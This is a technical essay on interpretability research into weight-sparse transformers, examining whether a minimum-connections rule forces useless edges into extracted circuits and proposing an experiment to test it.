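In a weight-sparse transformer, an edge is simply an entry in a weight matrix, so edge pruning could avoid this problem. With a matrix Z of on/off masks, a layer would calculate

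y = (Z ⊙ W) x + ((1 − Z) ⊙ W) x̄,

where x holds the current inputs and x̄ their means over the pretraining data. An edge that is off contributes a constant, as it does when node pruning deletes its source. The zeros in W need no masks, so a sparse model has far fewer edges to test than a dense one of the same width.

Pruning nodes first would reduce the work further. The string-closing circuit has nine edges, so a researcher could test each one individually. Bhaskar and colleagues also combined node and edge pruning. They added node masks, which could remove many edges at once, because edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity.

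If this procedure penalized each edge, it would delete inert and off-task edges, including forced ones, as long as removing them barely changed the task loss. Penalizing edges would also make comparisons between models fairer. In a dense model, node pruning retains every connection between a kept neuron and the kept channels of its block, however weak. Edge pruning might therefore shrink dense circuits more than sparse ones and narrow the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report.

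Edge pruning would not remove artefacts, however. A commenter on the replication points out that when a method can delete many parts of a large network, it can choose deletions whose effects cancel out, so the network still gives the right answer. Edge pruning has even more combinations to choose from because it uses a separate mask for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

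## What measurements of individual weights and circuits show

No published study appears to label the edges that a floor forced into a network and then check whether they appear in extracted circuits. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), one of the closest in design, trains small models with top-k masking and measures how sparsity affects claims about their circuits. But its standard sparse model keeps a quarter of its weights. At that density, even a neuron with only 64 possible inputs has 16 connections on average, so a floor of four would rarely apply. The other evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on weak weights and misleading circuits in general.

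### Removing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to describe, for single weights in MLP layers, the text on which each weight matters. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a body of text, run it again with the weight set to zero, and compare the two sets of predictions at every token.
2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total difference, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
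3. Give them to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions. Each is a short Python function that is true or false at every token.
4. Score the candidates and keep the best one.
5. Score that one again on text that the language model never saw.

To score a description f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true, and then everywhere except where f is false. Let Δ be the rise in loss when the weight is gone entirely, Δ_f the rise that remains when it works only where f is true, and Δ_¬f the rise that remains when it works only where f is false. The score is

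min(1 − Δ_f/Δ, Δ_¬f/Δ).

For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the best description was that the current token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at only those tokens recovered its whole effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none. A description that is true at nearly every token would trivially recover most of the effect, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any that holds at more than half of the tokens. With this limit, a function that picks tokens at random scores at most about 0.5, and the pass mark is 0.75.

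The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, a weight passes only if its average score over ten new text samples is reliably above the threshold.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
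| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%. Changing the language model that wrote the descriptions also shifted the absolute rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

At least 85% of the surviving weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description. A floor can't account for most of them. The Python model is about 99% sparse, and if it has the usual 2,048 residual channels, its neurons have about 20 inputs each. A floor of four would reserve a fifth of those weights, and masking would have kept many of that fifth anyway. The dense models, which had no floor or masking, did far worse.

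A weight that fails the test can also be meaningful. One weight in a string-closing circuit lowers the model's tendency to predict a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. Its best description scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could also refer to the previous eight tokens.

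### Weak weights that no floor forced

The effect of removing a single weight ranged from below the measurement's noise floor of 10⁻⁶ nats per token to above 10⁻³. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 10⁻⁴ had a robust description. One would expect a fan-in floor to retain weights at the bottom of the range, but several of the worked examples of such weights must have another origin.

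One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine input weights. Different weights respond to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, and some of the nine change the loss by less than 0.00001 nats. A floor of four has no effect on a neuron with nine input weights, so ordinary top-k masking kept the weak ones.

A neuron in the sparse story model is a more extreme case. It has 86 input weights, about five times the average for a model with 1,024 channels at a density of 1/64. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim analysed the 20 strongest. Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech such as "whispered", three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and most of the rest respond to punctuation. The other 66 weights had effects too small to distinguish from noise on the 5,000 sequences tested. More than three quarters of this neuron's inputs look useless, and a floor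 of four inputs per neuron can't have forced training to keep any of them.

In the Python model, a neuron that responds to double quotation marks has a better candidate for a forced edge. The neuron has exactly four input weights, and one of them has an effect at the noise floor. That weight's description still scored 1.00, which shows how unreliable the score becomes when Δ is almost zero. Whether the fan-in floor saved this weight depends on its size relative to the cutoff for the matrix, which the study doesn't give. The model may not have had a fan-in floor. The neuron's number doesn't match either of those in the published string-closing circuit, so the neuron probably comes from a different model in the same release.

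Even a weight that a floor did force could have a tiny average effect for reasons that have nothing to do with being useless:

- It may matter rarely. A weight that lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on one token in 100,000 has an average effect of 10⁻⁶.
- It may help on some tokens and hurt on others, so that the changes in loss cancel. The difference between the two sets of predictions would still reveal it, because that measure is never negative.
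- Another weight may carry the same signal and compensate when it is gone.
- The test text may lack the cases where it matters. The original Python training data is not public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a similar collection.

A first test would take little compute because it requires no training. Researchers could take the public weights of a model known to have had the floor and mark the weights that may have been forced, meaning those below the cutoff in neurons with exactly four connections. They could then run the per-weight procedure on marked and unmarked weights. If the marked weights had much smaller effects than unmarked weights just above the cutoff, that would be the first direct evidence that forced weights tend to remain unused.

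### Edges that a circuit leaves unused

Gao and colleagues counted every edge attached to the main components of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, including edges that play no part in the task.

| Circuit | Components counted | All their edges | Edges in the explanation | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | Two neurons, a query-key pair and a value channel | 41 | 9 | They are optimistic |
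| Counting brackets | Six channels | 283 | 4, in a simplified diagram | Probably difficult |
| Tracking a variable's type | Four query-key pairs and three value channels | 100 | Not given | Possibly difficult |

A floor of four on both sides would require 32 edges for the components of the string-closing circuit. The circuit also has 32 unused edges, but this match does not show that the floor put them there, because the nine useful edges count towards the minimum too. In the bracket-counting circuit, a floor could require at most eight edges per channel, or 48 of the 283, so at least 231 of the 279 edges missing from the simplified diagram must have survived for some other reason.

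Many of the edges that a circuit doesn't use probably do something else. They aren't spurious in the sense that matters here, since they don't appear in the circuit. When Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing nodes on ordinary Python code, some had a single meaning throughout and others didn't. A node with a second role needs edges for it. For example, a circuit for a task that involves only three-digit numbers could leave out the number-detecting neuron's inputs for one-digit and two-digit numbers, although the model needs them elsewhere.

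### Circuits that mislead for other reasons

A circuit can contain meaningless edges even if training never forced the model to keep any. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* shows this with a deliberately absurd task. The prompts are openings such as "when rita went to the woods," and the "correct" next word is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about ten nodes. The larger size is a warning sign, but a researcher who saw only the 30-node circuit might take it for a mechanism the model uses.

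Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One node in the first layer activated positively on men's names in the original model but negatively on women's names in the pruned model. After pruning, an attention head in the pronoun circuit that had originally attended to the name spread its attention evenly over all the words. The circuit still worked because the value channels that pruning had kept were close to zero on everything except names.

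The clearest failure came from prompts with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every prompt used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut. On prompts with two people of the same gender, they gave the right pronoun an average probability close to zero, compared with 81% for the original model.

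These models probably had the minimum of four, because their training code is "almost exactly copied" from Gao and colleagues and the post doesn't list removing the minimum among the differences. The failures don't depend on the minimum. The post cites earlier work in which similar masking methods got good results on vision tasks from untrained networks with random weights and no floor.

A floor could still make the problem worse by supplying more neurons and connections for misleading circuits. Pruning deletes most contributions to the residual stream, so the model's rescaling of the stream magnifies those that remain. A neuron that a floor barely keeps alive has a negligible output in the full model, but it could have a real effect in the pruned one. In the replication, circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss when the rescaling was frozen at its original values. It is unknown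 whether the connections that had benefited from the rescaling included any that were forced by a floor.

### Interference weights in dense models

Interference weights, which connect unrelated features, arise in dense models without any rule to protect them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, but 100 features can't all have orthogonal directions in 20 dimensions, so the network also learns interference weights.

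Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed. The real connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The same comparison might help identify useless forced edges, which should also vary from run to run. It is harder in a transformer because neuron 7 in one run need not correspond to neuron 7 in another, whereas each feature of the toy network is the same input in every run. Researchers would first have to pair up neurons that activate on the same text, and idle neurons may have no match.

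The later Transformer Circuits Thread study of a one-layer language model shows that weak connections are common. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average and 12.7% were dead. By the study's estimate, keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, and keeping 13.6% would preserve 99%. For the connections from a single token, the effect on predictions varied over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that mattered and those that didn't. Any threshold below which an edge counts as inert is therefore partly arbitrary, and a comparison of forced and free edges should report the whole distribution of effects.

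Interference weights arise because features share too few dimensions, while useless forced edges arise because the training rule requires a minimum number of connections per neuron. Deleting one virtual weight from the stored model changes many others. A forced edge is a single stored number, so a researcher can set a useless one to zero after training without changing the rest of the model.

### An experiment that would answer the question

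The existing test of lower minimums measured only the loss. A fuller experiment would train models with minimums of zero, one, two and four, using five random seeds for each and tuning the learning rate separately for each minimum. Models with the same seed would share their starting weights and the order of their training data. The published description does not define the rule exactly, so the experiment would need its own definition, ideally a floor on both the incoming and outgoing weights of every MLP neuron. An average fan-in of eight would work well, since a floor of four would then reserve half of the weights while still letting fan-in vary between neurons.

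At each masking step, the program would compute and log two masks with the same number of nonzeros, one with the floor and one without. A weight that is only in the first mask is forced, and a weight that is only in the second is displaced. The program would count these events for each weight and use the counts to sort the surviving weights into three groups: those still forced at the end, those the floor once saved but that later survived because of their size, and those that never needed the floor. The second group is of particular interest because it contains the connections that a floor is supposed to rescue.

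A floor of four connections per neuron raises the loss, and a model's loss is related to the size of its circuits, so comparing models at the same budget would mix the effect of the floor with that of the higher loss. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improves the loss but generally makes circuits larger. Researchers should therefore train models with each minimum at three or more L0 budgets, plot circuit size against loss, and compare the curves at the same loss.

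Each task would need circuits pruned by node and circuits pruned by edge, for example with Bhaskar and colleagues' method adapted to single weights. Because different pruning runs in the replication produced such different circuits, each extraction should be repeated several times with the rescaling frozen. A comment on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* suggests a stricter check, in which an adversary searches for the combination of deleted nodes that raises the loss most when restored. A circuit that works only because the effects of its deletions cancel out would fail this check.

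To compare forced and free edges, researchers would remove them one at a time from the full model on general text, from the full model on the task, and from the circuit. Comparing average effects would be unfair because, by construction, every forced weight is smaller than every free weight in its matrix. The fairest comparison is between weights just below the cutoff and weights just above it, preferably in the same neuron. It would also help to remove all the forced weights at once, and then an equal number of the smallest free ones. If 10,000 forced weights each lowered the loss by 10⁻⁷ nats, the effect of removing any one would be too small to detect, but together they could lower the loss by about 0.001 nats.

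The experiment also needs a control in which some edges are known to be useless. Researchers could add small random weights between randomly chosen nodes of a finished model, confirm that the added weights don't affect its predictions, and count how many appear in the extracted circuits. This would show how often each extraction method includes useless edges.

The possible results would have quite different meanings:

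| Forced edges in node-pruned circuits | After edge pruning | Effect of removing them from the full model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Rare | None | The floor wastes weights but leaves circuits clean |
| Common | Mostly gone | None | Forced edges are inert, and node pruning lets them in |
| Common | Mostly gone | Only on other text | Forced edges work, but on other behaviours |
| Common | Mostly kept | Clear effect on the task | The floor supplied useful connections |
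| Common | Mostly kept | No effect on the task | The extracted circuits misrepresent the model |

Forced edges displace others, so the second row alone wouldn't prove that a floor makes circuits harder to read. Settling that requires comparing the total number of spurious edges per circuit, forced or free, with a minimum of four and with no minimum. The same models could also test Gao and colleagues' suspicion that the floor makes randomly chosen neurons look less meaningful, if people rated them without knowing each model's minimum.

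Extracting the circuits might take more compute than training the models. Four minimums, three budgets and five seeds make 60 models, which could be as small as the two-layer ones in the replication. Gao and colleagues use 256 pruning runs to tune the extraction for each model and task, so 20 tasks would require 307,200 runs for node pruning alone. Tuning on one seed and reusing the settings for the other four would reduce that to 61,440, plus the final extractions.

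The number of edges limits how small a difference the experiment could detect. Suppose circuits average 30 edges. Then 20 tasks with five seeds each would give 3,000 edges for each minimum at a given budget. If 1% of them were forced and useless, the expected count would be about 30, with a margin of error of roughly 11. The true margin would be wider because edges in the same model aren't independent. The experiment could therefore show whether one edge in ten is spurious because of the floor, but it probably couldn't distinguish one in 100 from one in 200.
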